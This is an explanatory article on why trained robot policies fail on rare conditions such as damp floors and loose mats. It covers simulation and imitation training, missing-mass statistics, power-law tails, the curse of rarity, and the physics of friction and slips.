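# The long-tail problem in robot perception and control: why rare surface and scene changes defeat trained robots

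## How robots are trained and what the long tail is

Most new robots that walk or handle objects run on a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movement. Engineers once wrote these functions by hand, but now a neural network usually learns them, either from practice in a physics simulator or from recordings of people doing the task. Robots trained this way work well in conditions that resemble their training but can fail suddenly in others. Many of the conditions that cause failures are individually rare, such as a damp tile, a worn sole, or a camera knocked a few degrees out of line. Together they make up the long tail, and they are numerous enough to limit how far anyone can rely on a robot outside a controlled site.

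Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a cup of tea from the counter to the kitchen table when it steps on a damp patch left by a badly wiped spill and, two strides later, on a loose mat that slides. It learned to walk in a simulator, on rigid floors that never dropped below a set level of grip, and it learned to handle cups from recordings that people made in dry, tidy rooms. The damp patch and the mat were left out unintentionally, because the simulator had no ready way to represent a mat and the people making the recordings had no reason to spill anything.

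Real systems already come close to this trip. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American robot maker Figure, shows a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes without human help. The dishes were plastic. *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, from the technology site The Decoder, points out that Figure published no error rate or number of attempts.

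Other suppliers tell users to keep robots off hazardous floors. In its *Walker S2 Product Manual*, the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH requires a level floor free of standing water, oil and loose cables. In *Operational Health & Safety*, the University of Melbourne's NExT Lab tells users of its robot dog to avoid icy, spongy or wet ground and to replace worn foot pads. Factories can enforce rules like these but households can't, and homes also vary far more than the sites where most robots now work.

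### Walking: practice in a simulator

Walking policies are mostly trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the policy outputs a movement, the simulator computes the physical result, and a reward function scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's neural network to make high-scoring movements more likely. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a widely used way to build walking controllers. The networks are small, below 10 million parameters in total, partly because they must run in real time.

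In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) trained one such system and ran it on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. When the task is to walk to a goal, the task reward is exp(−0.25d), where d is the distance to the goal in metres, so the reward rises towards 1 as the robot gets closer. Another reward favours human-like motion, and the attempt ends if the robot falls. Training runs 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 30,000 rounds of 24 steps each, or roughly 16,000 hours (nearly two years) of simulated time in total.

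Fifty times a second, the policy receives the tilt of the body, its rate of rotation, the angle and speed of every joint, the policy's own previous output and the current command. It gets the last five sets of these readings, about a tenth of a second's worth. It outputs 29 target angles, one per joint. A simpler controller then works out the motor effort, much as a spring and a damper would:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

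Here Kp sets the stiffness of the spring and Kd the strength of the damping.

Apart from the command and the previous output, all those inputs are proprioception, which is sensing of the robot's own body through joint angles, joint speeds, motor effort, tilt and acceleration. A policy limited to proprioception gets information about the floor only through the floor's effect on the legs. Exteroception is sensing of the surroundings by camera, depth camera or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). *PRIOR* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) gave a humanoid's walking policy a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. New depth images arrive 30 times a second, and the policy acts 50 times a second. In simulation, the full system succeeded on every inverted staircase in the test. Without the depth images, its success rate on them fell to 37.5%. Depth images help because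 they capture the shape of the stairs, but they would show little of a film of water, which has almost no shape.

The floors in these simulators are plain. Their grip depends on the coefficient of friction, μ, which is the largest sideways force a contact can hold divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. Cheng and colleagues drew μ at random between 0.3 and 1.5. Varying a simulator's settings at random within chosen ranges is called domain randomisation. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) and *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) both drew static friction between 0.3 and 1.6, and the second also added ground bumps of 1 to 5 millimetres. Han and colleagues went down to 0.2 and used four kinds of terrain: flat ground, boxes and two arrangements of stairs.

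If the damp patch in the kitchen has a μ of 0.25, three of these four projects never trained on anything so slippery. Their training may also lack the change from dry to damp. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* sets its physical parameters at the start of training, which would mean that a simulated robot never steps from a grippy tile onto a slick one.

The mat is even harder to include. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and either ignore irregular changes in surface and friction or reduce them to simple random noise. A mat bends, wrinkles and slides against the floor as the foot presses on it. Frey and colleagues list deformable ground and feet tangled in vegetation among the situations that current simulators cannot reproduce.

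### Handling objects: learning from demonstrations

Policies, the networks that control a robot's movements, mostly learn to handle objects by imitation. A person steers the robot's arms remotely, often through a virtual-reality headset, while the system records the camera images and the movements. The policy then learns to output the movement the person made in each situation.

Many of these policies are now vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large models that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot recordings. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey, writes the policy as π(A | o), where the observation o consists of the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. The output A is usually a "chunk", a sequence of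 future movements that the robot carries out before switching to the next one.

The models output movements in chunks because they run slowly. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, runs about six times a second on a high-end desktop graphics card. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk, and the robot carries out the movements at up to 50 per second. Most VLA models also receive only current observations. If the cup or the robot's arm hides the damp patch, nothing in the model's input records that the patch was in view earlier.

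The recordings are large by the standards of robotics, at about 10,000 hours for π0 and 20,000 for another model, LingBot-VLA. They still cover only what the operators happened to do, in the rooms where they did it. Some recent models also train on failed attempts, labeled by how well each one went, but this adds only the failures that occurred during recording.

The tea-carrying robot needs both kinds of training, and Figure's system shows one way to combine them. A small network that handles balance runs 1,000 times a second. It trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and learned to track over 1,000 hours of human motion. Its only inputs are joint readings and the motion of the body, so it has to catch a slip without an image of the floor. A second network takes in the cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint readings, and sends it whole-body joint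 targets 200 times a second. A third, slower model interprets the scene and the instruction. The second network could in principle steer the robot around a wet patch, but only if its training connected the look of wet tile with a different way of walking.

### The training distribution and the tail

The training distribution is the range of conditions that occur in a policy's training and how often each one occurs. The deployment distribution is the range and frequency of conditions the robot encounters in use. The two can cover the same range but differ greatly in how often each condition occurs. A condition outside the range covered in training is out-of-distribution.

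Conditions can also change partway through a job. The robot-arm benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 22 kinds of change present when the task begins, such as a moved camera or a rearranged scene, and 20 that appear while the robot is working, such as an object that shifts or a camera that cuts out. The mat is a change of the second type because it starts moving only under the robot's weight, whereas the damp patch is there before the robot sets off.

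A robot can meet rare conditions often if there are enough of them. If condition i turns up on a given trip with probability pᵢ, and the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With invented figures of 500 conditions, each occurring on one trip in 10,000, that chance is about 4.9%, or one trip in twenty. A robot that crosses the kitchen ten times a day would then meet a rare condition about every other day, usually a different one from the last time. Fixing one hazard therefore barely changes the total risk. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which proposes robots that store lessons from failures explicitly, also points out that each failure teaches little until someone has worked out its cause.

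The long tail overlaps with another problem, the sim-to-real gap: the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the mismatch between the two environments, which they call the reality gap, from the resulting loss of performance. For a policy π they define the performance gap as

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the total reward the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. An average can hide the tail. A robot that completes 99.5% of its simulated trips and 99% of its real ones has a gap of half a percentage point in success rate, and it may still fall on every wet floor it meets. The reverse can happen too: a simulator could model dry tile perfectly and contain no mats at all.

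### Absent, scarce and indistinguishable conditions

People often say that a robot failed because it "hadn't seen" a condition, but that phrase covers three situations that need different remedies.

A condition may be **absent** from training, as the mat was. The policy still outputs a full set of joint targets, because that is all it can do, but training never tested those targets on a floor that moves. Sometimes widening a training range is enough to fix the problem. Cheng and colleagues trained their box-carrying policy on boxes with a friction coefficient (μ) between 1.0 and 1.6. A greasy box at 0.5 falls outside that range, but a simulator could easily supply one. To train for the mat, someone would first have to build a workable model of cloth sliding on tile.

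A **scarce** condition occurs in training, but too seldom to shape the policy much. When the friction coefficient μ is drawn evenly between 0.3 and 1.5, only about 8% of floors fall below 0.4, so the policy learns mostly from floors with more grip. The direct evidence on scarcity comes from object handling. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) compared a policy trained on a balanced set of tasks with one that saw few demonstrations of some tasks. On those rare tasks, the second policy was four times as likely to fail while moving the gripper towards the object, before any delicate handling began.

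Rare surroundings similarly reduce success when the task stays the same. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) fixed the instruction, the target object and the goal, and varied only the other objects in the scene. Both in simulation and on a real robot, success generally fell as the scenes became rarer in the training set. The paper's remedy raised average success on the real robot from 28.5% to 34.3%, but most attempts still failed.

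Some conditions are **indistinguishable** from normal ones because the robot's sensors return the same readings in both, even though the condition may be common in training. Friction is the clearest case. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard equations for rigid contact, in which the force on a foot depends on the friction coefficient, μ, only while the foot is sliding. If a step pushes sideways with a quarter of the force that presses the foot down, the foot holds whether μ is 0.3 or 0.9, and the forces on the leg are identical. The robot therefore can't use proprioception to tell the two floors apart until a foot starts to slip.

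A depth camera may not help either. Han and colleagues chose their image resolution so that the robot could detect height differences of 5 centimetres, which is enough for stairs but too coarse for a thin mat. A colour camera might detect the sheen of water or the edge of the mat, but walking policies often don't use colour images.

If a dry floor and a damp one produce the same sensor readings, the policy gives the same output on both, and more training data alone cannot teach it to tell them apart. Training can still produce a gait cautious enough for either floor, or a quick reaction once the robot starts to slide. To distinguish the floors before it slides, the robot needs another sensor or a movement that tests the surface.

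The damp patch can belong to all three groups. It is absent from most of the training setups above if its μ is 0.25 and scarce if its μ is 0.35, and at either value the robot can't detect it from a gentle enough step. If an engineer treats the patch only as missing data and adds slippery floors to the simulator, the robot may still step onto it at full speed.

### What legged robots can do in 2026

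Legged robots have become much more capable. Four-legged machines inspect offshore oil and gas platforms, mines and power plants, and humanoids have begun to take on factory and warehouse work. Frey and colleagues judge that current robots cross flat ground reliably and are increasingly able to handle rough and broken terrain, including gaps, but are weak at understanding what the ground is. A person walking over loose stones or branches looks a few steps ahead, guesses how each surface will behave and places each foot to suit. Robots mostly work from the shape of the terrain and lack both the ability to predict how a surface will behave and the careful footwork.

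A kitchen floor is about the easiest terrain there is in terms of shape, and the damp patch and the mat hardly change that shape.

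## Why a training set misses so many conditions

A training set is a finite sample of the conditions a robot could meet, and such a sample nearly always misses part of a long tail. Statisticians can estimate how large the missing part is, using a method they developed for other purposes. Zoologists wanted to know how likely the next animal was to belong to an unrecorded species, and codebreakers wanted to know how likely the next cipher key was to be one they hadn't seen.

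### Missing mass

Episodes fall into kinds, such as "dry tile in daylight" or "damp tile under a lamp", and pⱼ is the probability that an episode is of kind j. After n training episodes, some kinds have not occurred. The missing mass is the sum of their probabilities, which is the chance that the next episode is of a kind never seen in training.

Nobody knows the pⱼ, so nobody can compute the missing mass directly. I. J. Good and Alan Turing proposed an estimate that needs only the sample, as Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) recount in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*:

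missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

This works because an episode whose kind occurs exactly once in the sample has no match among the others, so it would have been new to a robot trained only on them. The share of such episodes is a fair guess at the chance that the next episode will be of a new kind (the missing mass). Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) state in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that the estimate from n episodes has the same expected value as the missing mass after n − 1 episodes.

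Suppose a home robot faces 1,000 rare conditions, each with probability 1 in 10,000 per episode, and never two at once, so 10% of episodes include one. The chance that a given condition never occurs in 10,000 training episodes is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, so training misses about 370 of the 1,000 conditions. Those missed conditions occur in about 3.7% of new episodes. An engineer who didn't know how many conditions existed could estimate this rate from the training log by dividing the number of conditions that occurred exactly once by the number of episodes. Here that is, on average, about 370/10,000, or 3.7%.

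Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can reliably get within a small percentage of the missing mass for every possible distribution, because two distributions can produce identical samples and still differ in what the samples left out. The estimate does work for the heavy tails that matter here, where many rare kinds hold much of the probability.

A harder problem for robots is deciding what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) encountered this problem in wearable-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting and so on. They extended missing mass to include kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times. Two people's recordings gave 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone, 44 when the sensor's tilt was added, and 78 when the intensity of the movement was added too. The share of probability in kinds with few examples grew with each split. With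 a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples.

A figure for missing mass means little unless we know how conditions were divided into kinds. If "kitchen" is one kind, the tea-carrying robot has already seen it, but if every arrangement of crumbs is a separate kind, every episode is new. Conditions should count as different kinds when they require the robot to move differently, though engineers often learn which differences matter only after a failure.

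### When the tail follows a power law

In the example, all the rare conditions were equally likely, which makes the tail easy to exhaust. Each further 10,000 episodes cuts the missing mass by a factor of about 2.7. A more realistic tail has some conditions that are fairly rare and many more that are much rarer. The usual model is a power law, in which the k-th most frequent condition has a probability proportional to k^(−a), where a > 1.

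Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that only memorises. It answers correctly for any kind it has seen and fails on every other, so its expected error equals the missing mass. For a power-law tail this falls in proportion to

n^(−(a−1)/a)

The formula can be roughly derived as follows. After n episodes, the learner has met most kinds whose probability is above 1/n, which are those up to about rank n^(1/a). The total probability of kinds beyond rank K shrinks as K^(−(a−1)). Substituting K = n^(1/a) gives n^(−(a−1)/a).

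At a = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the missing mass takes 2³ = 8 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much. At a = 1.2, halving it takes 64 times as much. The table compares the two kinds of tail, both starting with a missing mass of 3.7% after 10,000 episodes.

| Training episodes | Missing mass, equally rare conditions | Missing mass, power law with a = 1.5 |
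|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 20,000 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 80,000 | 0.003% | 1.8% |
| 10,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.37% |

The largest collections of training video have long tails. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.15 million clips, filmed by 14,019 people wearing head-mounted cameras during manual tasks, to train world models, which predict what a camera will show after a given movement. Of 116 types of environment, 34 account for 90% of the clips. Of 32,051 tasks, 3,745 account for 90% of the clips, and the other 28,000 or so share the remaining 10%. *EgoScale* (2026) reports a similar tail of environments in its human video, with homes and flower shops among the most common. Robot demonstrations are biased further because the people recording them tend to use a few fixed layouts, repeat their own habits and work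 wherever it is convenient (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*).

That bias matters because the calculations above assume that the conditions in training and use are independent draws from the same distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues warn that independence is often unrealistic, as with words in a sentence. It is also unrealistic for a hundred demonstrations recorded in one room on one afternoon, because they all share a floor.

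Dong and colleagues show how far off the estimate can be. Their 1.15 million training clips cover 116 types of environment. At most 116 types could have occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another clip shows a new type can't exceed about 0.01%. But in a second set of recordings, made at other sites by other people with other cameras, a quarter of the clips came from types of environment that never appeared in training. The estimate can be sound for more recordings of the same kind and still be a poor guide to conditions in other people's homes.

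### How conditions multiply

A robot crossing a kitchen meets several conditions at once. If there are eight floor materials, four degrees of wetness, five kinds of lighting, five levels of clutter and five states of the robot's soles, from new to worn smooth, those 27 values produce 8 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 4,000 combinations. A sixth factor with five values, such as how full the cup it is carrying is, would raise the total to 20,000.

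A combination of conditions can be rare even when each condition alone is not. If one floor in 100 is damp, one robot in 20 has worn soles and one trip in 10 takes place in dim light, and these are independent, all three coincide on one trip in 20,000. A training set of 10,000 trips would have about a 61% chance of missing that combination, though it would include around 100 trips on damp floors, 500 with worn soles and 1,000 in dim light.

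Continuous quantities make the count far larger. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton estimates the state space of a two-armed mobile robot, meaning the set of arrangements of the robot and the things around it. The base needs three numbers (two for position, one for heading) and the torso one for height. Each hand needs six for position and orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. That is 18, and every object adds six more. If each number takes just ten values, a robot with N objects has 10^(18+6N) possible states:

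- one object: 10^24
- five objects: 10^48, approaching the number of atoms on Earth
- ten objects: 10^78, approaching the number of atoms in the known universe

Paxton's count covers only positions and gripper openings. It has no friction in it, no lighting and no water.

### Learning the structure instead

Most of those 10^78 states are useless or impossible, such as those with cups floating in mid-air or occupying the same space as the table. Paxton adds that the useful regions are relatively limited. Useful states also share elements, so a policy that can pick up a mug and can work at a low table may be able to pick up a mug from a low table without having practised it. If policies recombine what they have learned in this way, the number of combinations greatly overstates the problem. With N factors of k values each, covering every combination takes on the order of k^N changes to the scene,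 but showing each value at least once takes only about kN.

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, used a real robot arm to test whether policies could handle new combinations of factors such as object type, table height and camera position. Policies trained on data that varied the factors a few at a time succeeded in 59 of 90 tests, compared with 22 for policies trained on the same amount of data without deliberate variation. When the training on varied data did not also include a large earlier collection of robot recordings, successes dropped from 59 to 28.

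Training on each value once is often not enough, however. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 combinations. When they trained a policy on four combinations that together included every object, container and button, it succeeded on less than 1% of attempts at unseen combinations. Training on eight combinations raised this to 24%. With 16, chosen so that every pair of values occurred exactly once, the policy succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48, practically the same as the 78.6% achieved by training on all 64.

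The 4,000 combinations in the invented kitchen contain only 287 pairs of values, and a well-chosen set covering all of the pairs might not need many more than the minimum of 40 episodes.

Whether covering pairs of conditions is enough depends on how the conditions interact. In the simulated task, the colour of the button has no effect on how to grip the object. But the condition of a robot's soles does affect how it should walk on a given floor. A worn sole may hold on dry tile and a new sole on damp tile, while a worn sole slides on damp tile. If the robot is also carrying a full cup, its usual recovery movement becomes a bad one. Wang and colleagues expect longer tasks to need coverage of larger groups of factors. Recombination also requires each individual value to be in the training data, so a robot can't learn about the loose mat by combining floors it already knows.

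*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) gives a theoretical version of this last point. The networks in the study were trained on artificial data built from reusable parts by layers of rules, so a network that learned the rules could handle combinations it had never seen. How often each rule was used at one layer followed a power law. In classification, the error eventually fell with the same exponent as for Hutter's pure memoriser. Learning the structure changed how much data the network needed before that decline began, but the rare rules still determined the rate afterwards. When the network instead had to predict the next item in a sequence, the layered structure determined the exponent. A robot policy does not exactly match either task, so it is unclear which result fits it better.

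Some physical behavior may also be hard to learn from recordings, however many there are. Dong and colleagues measured how closely the outlines of hands and objects in predicted video matched the real ones, on a scale where a perfect prediction would score about 0.9. In models that received the position of the hands and arms as an extra input, the score for objects rose by only 0.09 as training grew from 300 to 30,000 hours. The fitted curve levels off at 0.565 for objects and about 0.80 for hands. Dong and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an object's response to a push depends on its mass, friction and stiffness, which a single image doesn't fully reveal, and because the hand usually hides the point of contact. Whether a robot's foot slips depends on similar hidden properties.

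### Why a rare condition counts for little in an average

A scarce condition has little effect on a policy because standard training, by trial and error or by imitation, improves an average over episodes:

average score = Σ pⱼ × (score on kind j)

Training that maximizes the average score weights each kind of condition by how often it occurs. Suppose a brisk gait scores 1 on dry floors and 0 on damp ones, where the robot falls, while a careful gait scores 0.95 on both. If a share q of training episodes has damp floors, the brisk gait averages 1 − q, which is higher than the careful gait's average whenever q is below 5%. When q is 1%, the brisk gait averages 0.99, so training works as designed when it teaches a robot that can't tell the floors apart to walk briskly, even though the robot then falls on every damp floor.

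A robot that can tell the floors apart doesn't face this trade-off, because its policy can hold a separate response for each. But it still gets only a weak signal for learning the response to the rare one. Cheng and colleagues trained their walking policy on 4,096 simulated robots at once. If one robot in 10,000 meets a given condition, about two-thirds of batches that size contain no example of it, and most of the rest contain only one.

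Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, examines what a learner should do with a subpopulation it has seen exactly once. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations with long-tailed frequencies, and assumes that a learner often can't predict well on a subpopulation before seeing an example of it. In a training set of n examples, a lone example may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, in which case learning it improves later predictions, or from one so rare that it will probably never return. The learner can't tell which. Feldman proves that a learner that doesn't fit these lone examples does worse than the best possible one, because subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n add up to a substantial share of a long-tailed distribution.

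In one worked example, a training set has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, and the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. By the Good–Turing estimate, 17% is also roughly the chance that the next example is of a kind not yet seen.

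Feldman's theory concerns classifiers, which assign labels to things such as images, but demonstrations raise the same difficulty. If an operator once grips a cup unusually low, that may be the right way to hold a greasy cup, or the operator's hand may have slipped on the controller. One recording is not enough to tell which, and a training method that smooths out unusual actions discards useful grips along with mistakes.

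### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) call this difficulty the curse of rarity. They define it as the problem that safety-critical events are so improbable that most available data contain little information about them, and that the amount of data needed to learn about them grows dramatically as they become rarer. They distinguish it from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible situations explodes as the number of variables rises, as in Paxton's 10^78. Deep learning has made great progress against dimensionality, for example in the game of Go, but Liu and Feng see little progress so far against rarity.

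Their argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network's parameters. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that normal events contribute zero on average and that only the critical events, a share ρ of the total, carry information. The batch estimate is still correct on average, but its variance is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that counts normal events as zero. If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, and noise from ordinary driving hides what the network could learn from the critical events.

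This result depends on two assumptions that suit different stages of training. The first is that normal events contribute nothing to learning on average, which is plausible once a car has mastered ordinary driving but plainly false at the start. The second is that gradients are about as large on normal events as on critical ones, which Liu and Feng think is most likely at the start. The factor of a million is therefore best taken as an illustration of the mechanism, which doesn't depend on the exact figure.

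*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), co-written with Liu and Feng, extends the idea from cars to robots, including household ones. Much of it carries over. Robot policies also learn from averages over batches, and most steps on a kitchen floor teach nothing about slipping. Liu and Feng's warning also applies to robots. They say that crashes alone are not enough and that the critical data must include near misses, which for a walking robot would be the slips it recovered from.

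The numbers from driving apply less well to robots. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, whereas He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Damp kitchen floors are more common than that in many homes. Each condition in a robot's tail is therefore less rare than a fatal crash and adds less noise to training. But cars all do roughly one job, and their makers can log millions of miles of driving. Paxton argues that most working robots do narrow jobs in controlled places and rarely meet anything new.

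Robot developers also have more control over ρ. Someone training a walking policy in simulation can put damp floors in a fifth of all episodes, and the only drawback is somewhat worse performance on dry floors. The equivalent with recorded demonstrations is to show the rare examples more often, but *Beyond the Majority* found that this improved performance on rare tasks only slightly, since repeating a few recordings adds no new ones.

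## What happens when a foot meets a damp patch or a loose mat

Friction keeps a foot from sliding, and some tiles lose more than four-fifths of their friction when wet. Whether the robot then falls depends on how hard its foot pushes sideways and how its controller responds in the next few tenths of a second.

### The limit of grip

Coulomb's law is the standard simple model of dry friction. A foot holds as long as

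sideways force ≤ μ × normal force

where the normal force is the force pressing the foot onto the floor. Suppose a leg presses down with 200 newtons (N), about the weight of 20 kg, and the step needs 60 N sideways. On dry tile with a μ of 0.8 the floor can supply up to 160 N, so the foot holds. On a slick patch with a μ of 0.1 it can supply only 20 N, and the foot slides.

The same rule can be stated as an angle. Forces of 60 N sideways and 200 N downwards combine into one force tilted 16.7° from the vertical. The foot holds if that force lies inside the friction cone, a cone around the vertical with a half-angle of arctan μ. The half-angle is 38.7° when μ is 0.8, so the foot holds, but only 5.7° when μ is 0.1, so it slips. Extra weight increases both parts of the force in proportion and leaves the tilt unchanged, so a heavier robot with the same gait slips on the same floors. Shorter steps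 help because they keep the leg closer to vertical.

Until the foot slides, static friction supplies exactly the force the step needs, up to a limit. Once the foot slides, kinetic friction opposes the motion with a roughly constant force, usually weaker than the static limit. If the static coefficient is 0.32 and the kinetic one 0.25 (invented values), the foot in the example holds at 63 N but slides at 65 N, and friction drops to 50 N. A push 1 N over the limit thus leaves friction 15 N short of the force the step needs. Ma, Or and Ames (2018), in *Dynamic Walking on Slippery Surfaces*, describe a walking robot's motion with one set of equations for a foot that sticks and another for a foot that slides, switching from the first to the second when the force reaches the static limit.

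In *Walking on Roofs*, Dettmar and Roennau (2026) could not reliably measure a static friction coefficient for a Unitree Go2 robot dog's soft, hollow rubber feet, because the rubber deforms before it slips. Even so, when the robot walked on sloping roof tiles, its feet slipped off abruptly rather than sliding continuously.

### How much friction floors supply and steps need

Water affects some floors far more than others. In *What Makes a Floor Slippery?* (2021), Sudoł, Małek and colleagues dragged rubber and leather sliders over six kinds of ceramic tile. *Comparative Analysis of Slip Resistance Test Methods for Granite Floors* reports similar measurements on granite. *Development and validation of the TexCoMP model* describes tests of shoes on ceramic tiles with 10 millilitres of water per square metre, a film averaging 0.01 millimetres thick.

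| Floor | Contact | μ dry | μ wet or damp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unglazed tile, polished before firing | Rubber | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| The same tile | Leather | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Unglazed tile, semi-polished, rougher | Rubber | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Unglazed tile, semi-polished, smoother | Rubber | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Glazed tile, unpolished | Rubber | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Polished granite | Rubber | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Brushed granite | Rubber | 0.68 | 0.66 |
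| Smoothest tile in the shoe tests | Shoe sole | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The tile with the best grip when dry was the most slippery when wet. Roughness didn't predict the loss of grip either, since the rougher of the two semi-polished tiles lost most of its friction when wet and the smoother one lost almost none. A robot therefore can't infer a floor's wet friction from its dry friction. The coefficient of friction, μ, also depends on the material touching the floor, as the difference between rubber and leather shows.

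People need little friction to walk. *State of science*, a review of slips and falls at work by Chang, Leclercq and colleagues (2016), reports that walking in a straight line requires a coefficient of friction of about 0.2 and turning as much as 0.36. Walking faster usually raises the requirement. Most of the wet floors in the table would provide enough friction for walking straight ahead, but several would leave little or no margin for a turn. The wet tile polished before firing would be too slippery for either under a rubber sole, but under leather its coefficient of 0.38 would be just enough even for a turn.

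Robots can need much more friction than such averages suggest, so a floor with enough friction for the average force in a step can still be too slippery for the peak force. Dettmar and Roennau measured a sliding coefficient of 1.14 between the Go2's rubber foot and the flat part of a roof tile, which in theory is enough for a slope of 48.8°. But the robot lost its balance standing still at 27.6° on average, and it often fell when walking at 25°, a slope that in theory needs a coefficient of only 0.47. Dettmar and Roennau explain that the slope shifts weight off the front feet, which reduces their grip, that the controller pushes off as it would on level ground, and that the hard rubber does little to soften impacts. Feet also slipped off the small steps between rows of tiles, even when the test roof was level.

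### From a slip to a fall

Suppose the robot carrying the tea is walking at 0.8 metres per second when its leading foot lands on the damp patch. The foot usually lands with some forward speed, which friction has to stop. Coulomb's limit on friction applies during the impact too, so on a slick enough surface the foot keeps sliding. In a gait that Ma and colleagues computed for a slippery surface, the foot touches down moving forward at 0.37 metres per second and is still sliding at 0.25 metres per second just afterwards.

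The robot's weight then moves onto the foot. With a μ of 0.1, friction cancels 20 N of the 60 N push in the earlier example, and the remaining 40 N accelerates the foot. If the foot and lower leg behave like a 4 kg mass (another invented figure) and the leg keeps pushing equally hard, the foot slides 5 cm in the first 0.1 seconds and 20 cm in the first 0.2 seconds. A policy that acts 50 times a second can respond about five times during the first 5 cm.

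The spring-like joint controllers can make a slip worse, because a policy often makes a leg push by setting a target angle beyond the joint's actual position. When the floor stops resisting, the spring drives the leg towards that target. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, 2025) wrapped a six-legged robot's feet in plastic sheeting and walked it over foam padding covered in oiled plastic film. Under an ordinary spring-and-damper controller, a severe slip led to excessive joint torques and a collision between joints. The same policy avoided both when its commands went through a controller that limited torques, joint angles and the forces at the feet.

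Meanwhile the robot may lose track of its own speed. Legged robots typically have no direct measurement of how fast the body is moving, so they work it out from the legs:

body velocity = foot velocity − velocity of the foot relative to the body

The joint sensors and gyroscope supply the last term. The usual method sets the velocity of a foot on the ground to zero. *MUSE* (2025), a state estimator for four-legged robots, notes that this is correct only when the foot doesn't slip. If the body is moving at 0.8 metres per second and the foot slides forward at 0.5, the formula gives a body speed of 0.3.

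That error can put the next foot in the wrong place. The simplest model of balance treats the robot as a weight on top of a massless leg. In this model, the robot can stop by stepping a distance v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.8 metres, the true speed gives a distance of 23 cm and the mistaken speed gives 9 cm, so the foot lands 14 cm short and the body topples forward over it.

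Practical estimators reduce this error by combining the leg calculation with accelerometer readings, and many ignore a leg whose motion disagrees too strongly with the rest. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* that the threshold for ignoring a leg is hard to set. A loose threshold misses small slips, while a strict one can classify every leg as slipping, which makes the estimate drift away completely. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the level of foot slip and the estimation error, so slip accounted for a little under half of the variation in error.

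Some learned policies skip this calculation. The walking policy of Cheng and colleagues, for example, does not take body speed as an input. It can still go wrong in a similar way, because it learned how joint movements relate to balance on floors where the feet mostly didn't slip.

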